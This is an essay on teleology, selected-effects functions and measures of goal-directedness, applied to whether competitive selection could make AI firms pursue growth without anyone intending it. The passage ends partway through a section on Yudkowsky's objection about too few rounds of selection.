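# Goal-like direction from selection without an agent, from natural selection to AI firms

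## Apparent purpose without an agent, and the claim about AI firms

In natural selection, inherited traits become more or less common in a population because the organisms that carry them survive and reproduce at different rates. This can move a population in one direction for thousands of generations and produce traits that look designed, although nobody intends the result. Economists have long applied a similar idea to industries, in which some firms grow while others shrink, fail or sell themselves to rivals. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one such industry. Could competition among AI companies produce a lasting push toward growth and control of resources, whether or not anyone at those companies wants it? The answer depends on what selection can do without an agent, which biologists have studied the longest.

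### A bird that leaves before winter

The wood thrush, a North American songbird, flies south in the autumn and so escapes the cold and a shortage of food. A person who moved house every year ahead of the bad weather would be acting on a forecast. Biologists can explain the thrush's migration with three ordinary facts, without assuming that the bird or whoever made it foresaw the winter.

In a hypothetical ancestral population, nearly every bird stays put all year, but one in a hundred (the numbers are made up) tends to fly south when the days shorten because of an accident in its genes (variation). Its chicks tend to do the same (heredity). Birds that stay behind starve more often in winter, so the leavers raise 11 surviving offspring for every 10 the stayers raise (differential success). If offspring simply take after their parents, the ratio of leavers to stayers grows by a tenth every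 generation. It starts at 1 to 99, reaches 1 to 1 after about 48 generations and passes 99 to 1 after about 97. Real inheritance is messier, but the logic is the same.

Nothing in this process looks ahead. The genetic accident happened regardless of whether it would help. The bird responds to shorter days and doesn't need to know that winter is coming. Past winters selected among earlier birds by killing some of them, and today's thrushes are ready for the next winter only because it will resemble those. If winters stopped, the thrushes would keep leaving for some time.

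An eye or a wing takes many more rounds of selection than a fairly simple trait like a tendency to migrate. Each round starts from what the earlier ones left behind, and none needs a designer. In 1802 William Paley gave the most influential version of the argument from design, which holds that living things fit their lives so well that a benevolent creator must have made them that way. Darwin's theory of 1859 undercut this argument by explaining how selection could produce the same fit.

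### Teleology, and a word to replace it

Teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end, is explanation by goals or purposes. "Thrushes migrate in order to escape the winter" is a teleological sentence. Plato attributed the purposes in nature to an external craftsman who arranged things for the best, while Aristotle located them within the living thing, whose parts serve its own way of life. Both kinds of teleology outlived Darwin, but by the middle of the twentieth century many biologists rejected them. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr later grouped the reasons for this distrust into four, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996). Teleological talk seems to bring in a special life-force, to make the future cause the present, to clash with mechanical explanation, and to attribute minds to things that have none. The thrush example illustrates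 the second worry, because the winter has not happened yet when the bird leaves and so cannot cause it to leave.

Some biologists grew so wary of implying purpose that they would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. Colin Pittendrigh, best known for his work on daily rhythms in animals, thought this caution was confused, because one can describe a mechanism as directed at an end without holding that the end drives it. In a 1958 book chapter he proposed the word "teleonomic" for such systems. In a letter to Mayr, quoted in part in Information Philosopher's *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, he said he had wanted an inoffensive way to mention the "end-directedness of a perfectly respectable mechanistic system".

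Pittendrigh believed he had invented the word "teleonomy", but Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, found that the psychologist Floyd Allport had used it in 1937 for describing, without guessing at an inner cause, what a person habitually tries to do. Hennig also points out that Aristotle never treated ends as causes that push things along, as Pittendrigh claimed he did. Neither correction affects the useful part of Pittendrigh's proposal, which is to separate describing something as end-directed from explaining why it is.

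Mayr gave the word "teleonomic" a stricter definition. In essays that Junger (1993), *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*, excerpted for an email discussion group, he called a process teleonomic if it owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program. He used "program" broadly, to include the DNA of a fertilized egg, the things an animal has learned and the code in a computer. A rock dropped down a well always reaches the bottom, but only because of gravity, and Mayr called processes like that "teleomatic" instead. He considered a process teleonomic whether its program came from slow selection, learning or a single lucky mutation.

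Jacques Monod, the French molecular biologist, used the word much more widely in *Chance and Necessity* (1970). He argued that every living thing is an object with a project, which is to pass on the hereditary content of its species. In his view, anything that serves this project has teleonomic value, including the play of young mammals. Mayr complained that this left no difference between teleonomy and adaptation in general.

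For comparing organisms with firms, teleonomy is best defined fairly loosely, as apparent purposefulness that comes from an evolved mechanism or program rather than a plan. But Hennig's objection to Mayr applies to any definition of this kind. If "teleonomic" already means "directed by a program", nobody can first establish that a process is teleonomic and then ask whether a program is the reason. So the evidence that something behaves as if it had a goal should not depend on a theory about where the goal came from.

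None of these three biologists thought that evolution has a goal. Pittendrigh held that end-directedness belongs to biological organization, which an organism has and a population lacks. Mayr argued that no program guides a lineage. He wrote that the behaviour of an individual is purposive, but "natural selection is definitely not". Monod traced all novelty to random errors in the copying of DNA, and he thought that nobody could have deduced the course of life from first principles. Their opponents, such as Henri Bergson and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, believed that a creative force drove evolution or that it was heading towards some final state. A steady trend is poor evidence for such a belief, because the thrush population in the example went from 1 per cent migrants to 99 per cent without aiming at anything.

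### What a trait is for

A thrush's migration is still, in some sense, *for* escaping the winter, and philosophers have tried to explain that sense without appealing to foresight. A good account should distinguish a trait's function from uses it has by luck. Noses hold up spectacles, for example, but that is not what noses are for. Most philosophers also want the account to allow for failure, so that a heart with a hole in it still has the function of pumping blood, even though it pumps badly.

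Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts pump blood and also thump, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only the pumping is a function. Animals have hearts now because earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept their owners alive long enough to have offspring. The explanation therefore runs forward in time, although it seems to run from an effect back to its own cause.

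Wright wanted his formula to cover artefacts as well as organs, but its breadth left it open to counterexamples. Christopher Boorse replied in 1976 with the case of a man whose obesity keeps him from exercising. The lack of exercise is a consequence of the obesity and also helps to maintain it, so both of Wright's conditions hold, yet hardly anyone would say that the function of the obesity is to prevent exercise. Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) avoided such cases by requiring a history of selection. On their selected-effects account, a trait's function is whatever its earlier copies did that caused selection to spread or preserve it. The man's obesity has no function on this account because, although it persists, it was never selected over an alternative.

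On this account, a trait's function can change over time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, feathers may have spread because they helped in mating displays, then because they kept animals warm, and only later because they made good control surfaces for flight. Critics objected that the account leaves it vague when a trait gains or loses a function, and Peter Godfrey-Smith answered in 1994 by counting only recent selection. A harder problem is that a trait's value can depend on how common it is. If a trait helps its bearers while it is rare but hurts them once everyone has it, "it is there because it does Z" leaves out much of the explanation. Samir Okasha thinks this problem is limited if such populations usually settle into a stable balance.

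The standard account relies on some things out-reproducing others, but firms do not have offspring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frédéric Bouchard and Justin Garson have each argued that lasting longer than the alternatives can play the same role. If they are right, a business practice could have a selected effect without anything much like biological reproduction.

### The swamp organism

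The best-known objection to the selected-effects account concerns a creature with no past. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact physical double of himself. He was interested in whether the double would have thoughts, but the case works as well for organs. If the lightning made a wood thrush instead, its heart would pump, its wings would hold it up, and it would fly south in the autumn. But it would have no ancestors, so past selection could not explain why it has the parts it has. On the selected-effects account its heart would therefore not be for pumping, which many people find absurd. A historical case raises the same difficulty. William Harvey knew what hearts do for animals more than two centuries before Darwin, so it is hard to see how natural selection could be part of what "function" means.

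Millikan replies that she uses "function" as a theoretical term for explaining why traits are present, and was never defining the everyday word. An ordinary thrush has a heart because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood for millions of years, while the swamp thrush has one because of lightning. That is a real difference between the two birds, even if no examination of their bodies could reveal it. Another sense of "function" can capture what they have in common. Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that biologists often use the word for the contribution a part makes to what the whole system can do, and in that sense both hearts have the function of pumping.

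The reply has an awkward consequence, since a swamp heart that stopped would not be malfunctioning. It still seems right, but it concedes a lot. By Mayr's test, the swamp thrush's migration is as teleonomic as any other, because the program is there and it runs. So a thing can be fully goal-directed and owe none of that to selection. Likewise, a company set up last year to grow as fast as possible seeks growth because its founders planned it that way, and market selection has not yet had time to affect it. Anyone who wants to credit selection with the growth-seeking of AI firms needs evidence about their history as well as their current behavior.

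### The claim about AI firms

AI firms differ in how much of their money they put back into expansion, and in how hard they pursue capital, computing power, energy, data, skilled people and political influence. Some of these differences last because they are part of settled ways of doing business that outlive any one chief executive, and some spread because other firms copy them. The claim is that if the firms that expand and gather resources most eagerly grow faster or fail less often as a result, they will make up more and more of the industry, and their habits will become normal in it. The industry can become bent on growth in this way without any founder, investor or official intending it.

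Firms that grow faster than their rivals gain share by definition. The rest of the claim could be false. It holds that a lasting trait causes the growth, that this trait is a tendency to seek resources rather than, say, a better product, and that the effect is large enough to matter. The claim is compatible with people in AI firms having plans, and they have many. Where managers pursue growth because they like it, or because investors chose them for it, foresight explains some of what selection might otherwise explain.

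Judging the claim requires answering six questions. They are best answered in this order, because a "no" to an early one can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Is the pattern goal-like? Firms would have to keep returning to growth from different starting points and after setbacks. A rising line on a chart could be a rock falling down a well.
2. Can selection act on firms at all? Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection are easy enough to check in thrushes, but firms have no genes.
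3. Which way does selection push? That depends on which traits go together with faster growth across the industry, and firms that change their ways from within may be moving in the opposite direction.
4. What does it reward? It may not be growth: the economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets select for profits actually made, whatever the motive behind them.
5. How strong is it? A weak push can vanish under luck, or under the decisions of a few powerful people.
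6. Does the whole resemble one agent? An industry full of growth-seeking firms might still be only a crowd of rivals, with no goal that belongs to all of them together.

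## Telling whether a pattern of outcomes is goal-like

A record of past growth cannot settle whether firms keep returning to growth, because that depends on what they would do if something blocked it. Philosophers developed tests for this kind of persistence in the mid-twentieth century, after engineers had built torpedoes and other machines that correct their own course.

### Persistence and plasticity

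Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), R. B. Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1977) looked for signs of goal-directedness in behaviour rather than in minds. A system is persistent if it returns to its course after a disturbance. It is plastic if it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. A torpedo that homes in on the noise of a ship is persistent because it corrects for currents, and plastic because it can reach the ship from many launch points. Braithwaite emphasised plasticity, and considered a system more plastic the wider the range of circumstances in which it would still reach its end. Nagel's main example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys remove any excess and other tissues make up a shortage.

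Many systems pass these tests. A thermostat that controls both heating and cooling brings a room to 20 degrees whether the room starts warmer or colder, and does so again after someone opens a window. It seems right that the thermostat passes. But a marble in a bowl also passes, because it ends up at the bottom wherever on the rim it is released, and returns there if someone flicks it.

Suppose a laboratory adds the same antibiotic to ten flasks of bacteria, each with a different strain. Resistant cells take over most of the flasks, but their mutations differ. Some cells pump the drug out, some break it down, and some have an altered form of the molecule it attacks. If the experimenter then swamps a flask with susceptible cells, the resistant ones take over again, provided the drug is still there. Something similar happened in the wild when the white-throated rail, a bird from Madagascar,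 colonised the predator-free island of Aldabra and evolved into a flightless form. That form died out when the sea covered the island. After the sea fell, the same species colonised Aldabra again and lost its flight again.

A market also passes this test. When frost destroys part of the coffee crop, the price jumps, drinkers cut back, growers elsewhere plant more, and over some years the price falls back towards the cost of growing coffee. After a glut, the price rises back towards that cost as some growers quit. Nobody in the market is aiming for that price, because growers would like a higher one and drinkers a lower one.

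### Getting rid of the marble

Most people who have thought about the marble want to exclude it. Sommerhoff and Nagel added a condition, which Nagel called orthogonality, that the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently. The marble's position fixes the force that pulls it back, whereas cutting a wire in the thermostat can leave the room cold with the heater off. The condition captures a real difference, but it is hard to apply consistently. The thermostat obeys physical laws as strictly as the marble does, and a marble in a bowl on a space station stays wherever you put it, so its position alone doesn't fix the force either.

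*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) summarises the systems theorist Francis Heylighen's account, which treats a goal as an attractor, a state or set of states to which a system returns unless something pushes it too far away. He limits goal-directedness to systems far from equilibrium, which need a steady flow of energy to keep going. That excludes the marble but does not clearly exclude a candle flame, which burns fuel and recovers its shape after a puff of air. *A Matter of Time* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that a goal-directed system must maintain the conditions of its own continuation, so a target assigned by a designer is not enough. This excludes the thermostat. A firm could meet the condition, since a firm that cannot pay its bills ceases to exist, but its goal would then be survival, with growth as one possible means to it.

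The biologist Daniel McShea treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree and counts the marble as having very little of it. In his field theory, goal-directed things move inside something larger that guides them. For example, the sound around a ship guides a torpedo, and the ecology of an island guides a lineage of birds. In *Freedom and purpose in biology*, McShea (2016) argues that persistent and plastic behaviour occurs when a thing is partly free to wander and partly directed from outside. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) challenges the theory and describes it as modelling living things on artefacts.

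Under field theory, one kind of trend that matters for young industries is not goal-like. If every firm starts tiny and then grows or shrinks at random, the average size of the survivors will rise, because no firm can have fewer than zero employees. That limit is just arithmetic, so nothing is guiding these firms, and a firm that loses half its employees has no tendency to recover.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks the search for a purely behavioural definition has failed, for reasons beyond the marble counterexample. Behaviour alone doesn't settle which of several ends is the goal, and it gives no good account of a salmon heading for a home stream that has dried up. He suggests looking inside the system for a state that represents the end and helps produce the behaviour. He concludes that if goal-directed processes don't share such a state, they are probably a mixed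 collection that people group together because they all remind us of someone trying to do something.

This is less of a problem for firms, because their budgets, investment plans and bonus formulas represent ends and help to bring them about, and an outsider can sometimes read them. Experiments can also separate ends that usually go together. For example, freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day, and tests with artificial lights show that they are tracking a constant level of light. Selection probably favored this behavior for another benefit that varies with light, such as safety from predators. Similarly, a firm might pursue revenue while its market rewards profit.

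### The intentional stance and unity of purpose

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's test was whether attributing goals to something helps predict what it will do. He called this approach the intentional stance, which assumes that the thing has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. It works well on a chess program, because an opponent can often predict its next move by asking which would be best, without knowing any of the code. But saying that a marble in a bowl wants to be at the bottom adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity. Dennett saw no sharp line between really having goals and behaving as if one had them.

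The stance can lead to wrong predictions. *Portia* spiders, which hunt other spiders, make detours around obstacles even when this means losing sight of the prey, and they seem to survey the route first. Experiments show that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision. Someone who assumed the spider had a plan would correctly predict its usual detours, but not what it does when the lines are misleading.

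In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha adds that treating an organism as an agent makes sense only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, usually its fitness. A single trait can have a function whatever the other traits are doing, but only a whole organism can be described as wanting something, and only if its traits mostly serve the same goal.

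An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* fails this condition. Every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, which is what the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. Most of the ant's other behaviour still serves the ant, so a biologist who assumed that everything it does serves one goal would misunderstand it. Some male fruit flies carry genes on the X chromosome that prevent them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. This leaves the flies with far fewer sperm but benefits the X chromosome.

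The ant is a problem for a test based on persistence alone, because it climbs night after night towards an end that is not its own. Parts of a firm can also have conflicting goals. If a sales team earns bonuses for signing customers whom the firm can only serve at a loss, the firm may steadily pursue growth while its other departments try to keep it solvent. The coffee market is even less unified, since the people in it want opposite things.

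### Putting a number on it

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming it pursues a specified goal than by assuming it acts at random.

The observer first chooses which decisions to look at and writes the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. For every level of success that the system could attain, the observer then finds the most random behaviour that attains it. This yields a family of models from hopeless to expert, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed. MEG takes the model *m* that best predicts the actual behaviour and compares it with a blind guess:

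MEG = the maximum over *m* of the average of [log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

Here *s* is what the system observes, *d* is what it does, and *n* is the number of options. The average is over the system's actual behaviour. If there are several decisions, their terms are summed.

A mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model of the mouse gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A coin toss scores ln 0.5, about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because such consistency is just as unlikely to be an accident.

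MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world in which an agent walks to a goal square while wind pushes it towards a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. A firm's growth in a booming industry is likewise weak evidence that the firm is trying to grow.

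They also proved that if a system's decisions can affect a distant end only through an intermediate step, the system will look at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the end. If a founder wanted fame and could get it only by making the company larger, the company would look at least as directed towards growth as towards fame. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether a firm pursues growth for its own sake.

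The measure has serious limits. The observer must be able to run different strategies in the same environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough, and nobody can rerun the AI industry. The calculation may become unmanageable for large problems. The choice of variables matters greatly, because any perfectly predictable system gets the top score if its "goal" is defined as doing whatever it does. The score can also change when circumstances change.

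Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One problem is deciding whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Another arises when they add a second mouse, because each mouse's best move then depends on the other's, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The first problem seems less damaging, because once an observer has stated a goal and a set of variables, the value of 0.19 is not a matter of taste. The second is a bigger problem for anyone studying firms, which spend much of their time reacting to each other.

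Newer work has tried to separate wanting from being able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the share of its own ability that a system uses:

(actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose, for example, that random choices would build a tower 15 cm high and a model's skills would allow 18 cm. If the model builds 17 cm, it scores two-thirds. In tests from March and April 2025, most of the language models fell short of full use of their skills, often because they measured the blocks too few times. Everitt and colleagues also made a tower collapse partway through the job to see whether the model would start again.

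Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked a small language model to cross a grid to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. They also examined the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of its position and the goal. They think such checks are necessary because a system can fail through lack of skill or behave well for other reasons.

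The concept of a goal is not yet settled. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work still to be done.

### A direction, a drive and a goal of the whole

"The AI industry is bent on growth" can mean that growth-seeking firms make up an increasing share of the industry, which is a direction in the population. It can mean that each firm keeps seeking growth, which is a drive in each unit. Or it can mean that the industry pursues growth as a single body, which would be a goal of the whole. People switch between these claims without noticing, but each can be true when the other two are false.

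The bacteria show a direction only at the level of the population. Resistance spreads through the flask, although no cell seeks it and the flask as a whole has no aims.

Each poker player has a drive to win more chips, but the group as a whole has no such drive. The number of chips is fixed, and if the players are equally good, no style of play wins out over the others. Market share works the same way, since the shares of all firms always add up to 100 per cent however hard each one tries to increase its own.

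A termite colony building a mound is close to a case where only the whole has a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the goal of building a mound may predict what the colony does even if it is unreasonable to attribute that goal to any single termite. The colony can repair a hole without any change in the kinds of termite it contains. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, discuss an artificial case, a learning program with two parts. The "critic" has the objective of predicting rewards accurately, and the "actor" has the objective of getting high scores from the critic. Neither part has the objective of maximising the reward, but the program as a whole behaves as if it did.

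Jørgensen and colleagues also require a non-trivial agent to change its behaviour when its circumstances change. Without this condition, anything could count as an agent, because any behaviour is optimal for something that is indifferent between all outcomes. A firm that spent the same sum on expansion every year, whatever happened, would fail this condition.

### A checklist for firms

A firm has a drive to grow only if it keeps seeking growth when its leaders and circumstances change. Evidence of that drive therefore has to come from periods when they did change.

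| What happens | If a drive to grow survives | If growth depended on something else |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive leaves | After a pause, the firm again puts about as much of its income into expansion, even under an outsider with no loyalty to the old plans | Expansion stops, or continues only where it suits the successor |
| A supplier of chips or electricity cannot deliver | The firm looks for another route, such as a different supplier, rented computers or its own chip designs | The firm waits, or returns the unspent money to shareholders |
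| A new law forbids the firm to buy its rivals | The firm hires their staff, licenses their technology, expands abroad or lobbies for repeal | The firm complies and settles at its present size |

The evidence in each row can be misread. A board that wants growth will choose successors who want it too. The drive is then real, but it lies in the board's choices and could vanish with a new board, so a death or a hostile takeover gives better evidence than a planned handover. A firm that gives up after losing a supplier may have run out of money, so its response should be compared with what it could have done with the cash and staff it had, as in Everitt and colleagues' formula. Comparing the firm with rivals that faced the same shortage or law helps to show how much of the response came from the market as a whole.

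The psychologist Anthony Dickinson devised a test for rats that suggests a further check. Experimenters made the food from a lever unattractive, and if a rat kept pressing the lever anyway, Dickinson counted it as acting from habit. Similarly, if a firm keeps expanding long after expansion has stopped being profitable, for example by buying computers it has no plan to use, growth is no longer just a means to profit. It could be either a habit or something its managers want for themselves.

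What a system or firm says about its goal is weak evidence that it pursues it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale on which a system that can restate its goal but is easily diverted from it scores 1, only one step above a system with no goal. An observer should also decide in advance what will count as growth. If a firm dismisses a fifth of its staff to buy more chips, its headcount shrinks while its computing capacity grows, and an observer who chooses the measure afterwards can find a drive to grow in almost any set of accounts.

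## Checking whether selection can act on firms

Even if a firm passes every test for a drive to grow, that drive could come entirely from its founder. Selection can explain why firms with this drive are common only if an industry is a population that selection can change.

### Lewontin's conditions in an industry

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. A population will evolve, he wrote, while all of them hold:

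- Individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation).
- Those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction (differential fitness).
- Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations (heritable fitness).

Each has a rough counterpart in an industry. Firms differ in how they set prices, hire people and decide what to build. Some grow faster or last longer than others, partly because of those differences. A firm mostly operates the way it did the year before, and its spin-offs and imitators resemble it to some degree.

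Lewontin required neither genes nor scarcity for selection to act. He expected a population to evolve just the same if offspring resembled their parents because of culture. And when two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still becomes more common. So selection can act on an industry in which every firm is growing and none has failed.

The best trait depends on the surroundings. In a test-tube experiment that Lewontin describes, ordinary RNA molecules and a mutant kind each doubled in number every minute. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary kind took 4.1 minutes to double, while the mutant, which was resistant, took 2.0. Similarly, a habit of borrowing heavily to expand might put a firm ahead while lenders are generous but ruin it when they are not.

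Even when all the conditions hold, a population may not change. In the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives the example of two large and two small individuals. The large ones leave three offspring between them and the small ones only one, but one of the large parents' offspring is small. The next generation again has two of each. An industry could also stay the same if the firms keenest on growth grew fastest but became more cautious as they grew.

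### Routines and inertia

Thrushes resemble their parents mostly because they inherit their DNA. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed a counterpart for firms, the routine, which is a settled way of doing something. Some routines govern daily production, and others govern how the firm looks for better routines. Still others govern investment, such as a rule that half of each year's profit goes into new plant.

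Nelson and Winter gave reasons why routines last. A firm retains its know-how largely by using it, since the knowledge is spread over many employees, none of whom could write it all down. A routine can also work as a truce. Departments that fought over last year's budget will often accept the same split again, because reopening it would restart the fight. An investment rule can therefore outlast the people who introduced it.

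In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who studied organisations as populations, listed pressures that keep organisations as they are, including internal politics, legal barriers and the money already sunk in buildings and specialised staff. In 1984 they argued that selection itself produces inertia. Customers, investors and regulators prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did, and both require doing things in much the same way each time. Hannan and Freeman accepted that organisations change, but argued that if they change more slowly than their surroundings, an industry will change mainly because some organisations replace others.

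Still, routines are much less like genes than the comparison suggests. A board can try to revise an investment rule after a bad year, which an animal can't do with its genes. Nelson and Winter called their own theory Lamarckian, because firms can pass on what they have learned and tend to look for new routines when they are in trouble. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, accepts the analogy but points out that routines operate inside governance structures that people designed, and that organisations pass knowledge to one another as well as to their successors.

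### Growth in place of offspring

Firms occasionally have something like offspring, when a company spins off a division or employees leave to found a rival. But mostly they just grow, shrink or last.

Biologists have trouble telling growth from reproduction too. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, describes quaking aspens, where hundreds or thousands of apparent trees can rise from one root system. Some biologists count the whole grove as one individual that has grown. Daniel Janzen regarded a clone of dandelions as, in effect, a very large tree with no trunk. A coffee chain with a thousand branches raises the same problem, since it could be one firm that has grown or many that have reproduced. Godfrey-Smith takes a permissive view of reproduction and accepts that it comes in many forms and degrees.

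A kind of selection can act even on things that don't reproduce. When granite weathers, most of its minerals turn to clay but the quartz survives, which is why so many beaches consist of quartz. Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, simulated 5,000 entities that could only survive or perish, each with a fixed chance of surviving a round, drawn at random between 0 and 0.99. On average, about 2,475 remain after one round, and their mean chance of surviving the next is 0.66, up from about 0.50 for the original population. After ten rounds, about 410 remain, with a mean of 0.91. The population changes a great deal without any copying, but it is dying out and will never contain an entity more likely to survive than the best one it started with.

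Bourrat then let some entities produce new ones. If the new entities inherited nothing, the population still died out, only more slowly. If they inherited the ability to produce others, the population could sustain itself. But improvements could accumulate only when offspring also inherited the traits that had helped their parents. Okasha has dismissed selection among entities that survive without reproducing as uninteresting because it doesn't lead to adaptations. Bourrat thinks it could lead to them in principle, but only through a nearly impossible run of luck.

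Selection can act more easily on firms than on grains of quartz, because firms can grow and learn, and founders keep starting new ones. In *Populations without Reproduction*, Charbonneau (2014) argues that to evolve by selection, a population needs some way of generating members and some kind of memory, but that parents don't have to produce the new members or pass the memory on to them. Much of an industry's memory is in trade journals and in what people still know when they change jobs.

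Bouchard (2008), in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, proposed using the persistence of lineages to assess fitness, partly because of clonal plants. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has applied the idea to the whole living Earth, which has no offspring. He argues that something that changes as it persists will tend to gain features that help it persist longer. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, criticise Doolittle's work but think it helps clarify what such a theory requires. An old company with cash reserves, patents and friends in government fits Doolittle's idea quite well. But the traits that help a firm last, such as the caution that can keep a family brewery going for centuries, may not be the ones that make it grow.

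Justin Garson's generalized selected-effects theory extends the same idea to functions. A growing brain makes too many connections between its cells and keeps the useful ones, so a connection can have a function even though connections don't reproduce. Harder rocks on a beach also outlast softer ones, but Garson does not want to say that their hardness has a function. He therefore requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Firms that compete for the same customers and staff meet this requirement. If an investment rule is common because firms with it pushed out firms without it, the rule has a function, whatever the people who wrote it intended.

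Whether this is "really" natural selection matters less if populations can be Darwinian to different degrees. Godfrey-Smith places populations in a Darwinian space, with a dimension for each property that affects how much selection can do. They range from populations that can evolve eyes and wings to ones that barely count as Darwinian. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* uses this framework to ask whether AI systems will evolve selfish traits. Its marginal cases include empires and human societies, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. Firms are also marginal cases, as a comparison with thrushes shows.

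| Dimension | Wood thrushes | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | Genes copy almost exactly | Routines drift, and rivals copy them roughly |
| Source of inherited traits | Two parents | The firm's own past, its founders' old employers and any rival it imitates |
| Source of new variants | Accidents in genes | Mostly people trying to improve something |
| Size of changes | Usually small | Sometimes huge, as in a merger |
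| Dependence of success on the individual's own traits | Considerable, though storms kill good flyers too | Weaker where a rich owner covers the losses |

### Deliberate choice and missing mechanisms

The economist Edith Penrose attacked comparisons between firms and organisms in "Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm" (1952), partly in answer to Alchian's argument that markets select for profits whatever the motive. She objected that firms make choices. Unlike an animal, which cannot choose its genes, a firm can study its market and change its policy, or try to change the market to suit itself. She also pointed out that Alchian's argument relies on a motive to explain competition, although he hoped to do without one. Animals compete because they have more young than the land can feed, whereas new firms appear because somebody expects to make money.

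Alchian replied in 1953 that he had used biology only as an illustration and that his argument could stand without it. He had a point, because selection can work on variants from any source, including, as Godfrey-Smith notes, new variants that already tend to be useful. If ten managers deliberately choose ten strategies and eight fail in the market, the other two survive through selection as well as choice. But Penrose's objection does reduce how much selection can explain. The better managers are at foreseeing what will work, the fewer bad strategies there are for the market to eliminate. And a firm that can change the law or buy its rivals has some control over the conditions it must survive in.

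Social scientists often explain a practice by its benefit to some group. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social and political theorist Jon Elster set out what such an explanation needs to be valid. The practice must produce the benefit, the benefit must be unintended, and the group must not recognise that the practice produces it. The benefit must also keep the practice going through a causal feedback loop. Elster thought social scientists almost never showed that such a loop existed.

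"AI firms seek growth because growth serves capitalism" fails Elster's test because it leaves out how the benefit gets back to the firms' decisions. An explanation based on selection can supply that link. A firm that keeps a rule of investing more of its income grows faster, has more income to invest, and so makes up more of the industry. Evidence of this loop still has to come from the records of actual firms. If rivals notice that the rule works and adopt it on purpose, the explanation is no longer functional in Elster's sense, because people recognise the benefit and act on it.

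The philosopher G. A. Cohen answered that people can have good evidence for a functional explanation before they know the mechanism. Naturalists, for example, saw that animals' body parts suited the way they lived long before Darwin explained why. Cohen's point seems right in general, but it helps little with AI firms, because selection, imitation and investor pressure could all produce the same growth, and a law that stopped one of them might not affect the others.

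### Poor copying and too few rounds

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) accepts that incompetent companies go bust but denies that this has much effect. Stars that burn out early also disappear from the night sky, but a long-lived star does not cause later stars to burn longer, and nobody expects stars to have intricate parts for saving fuel.

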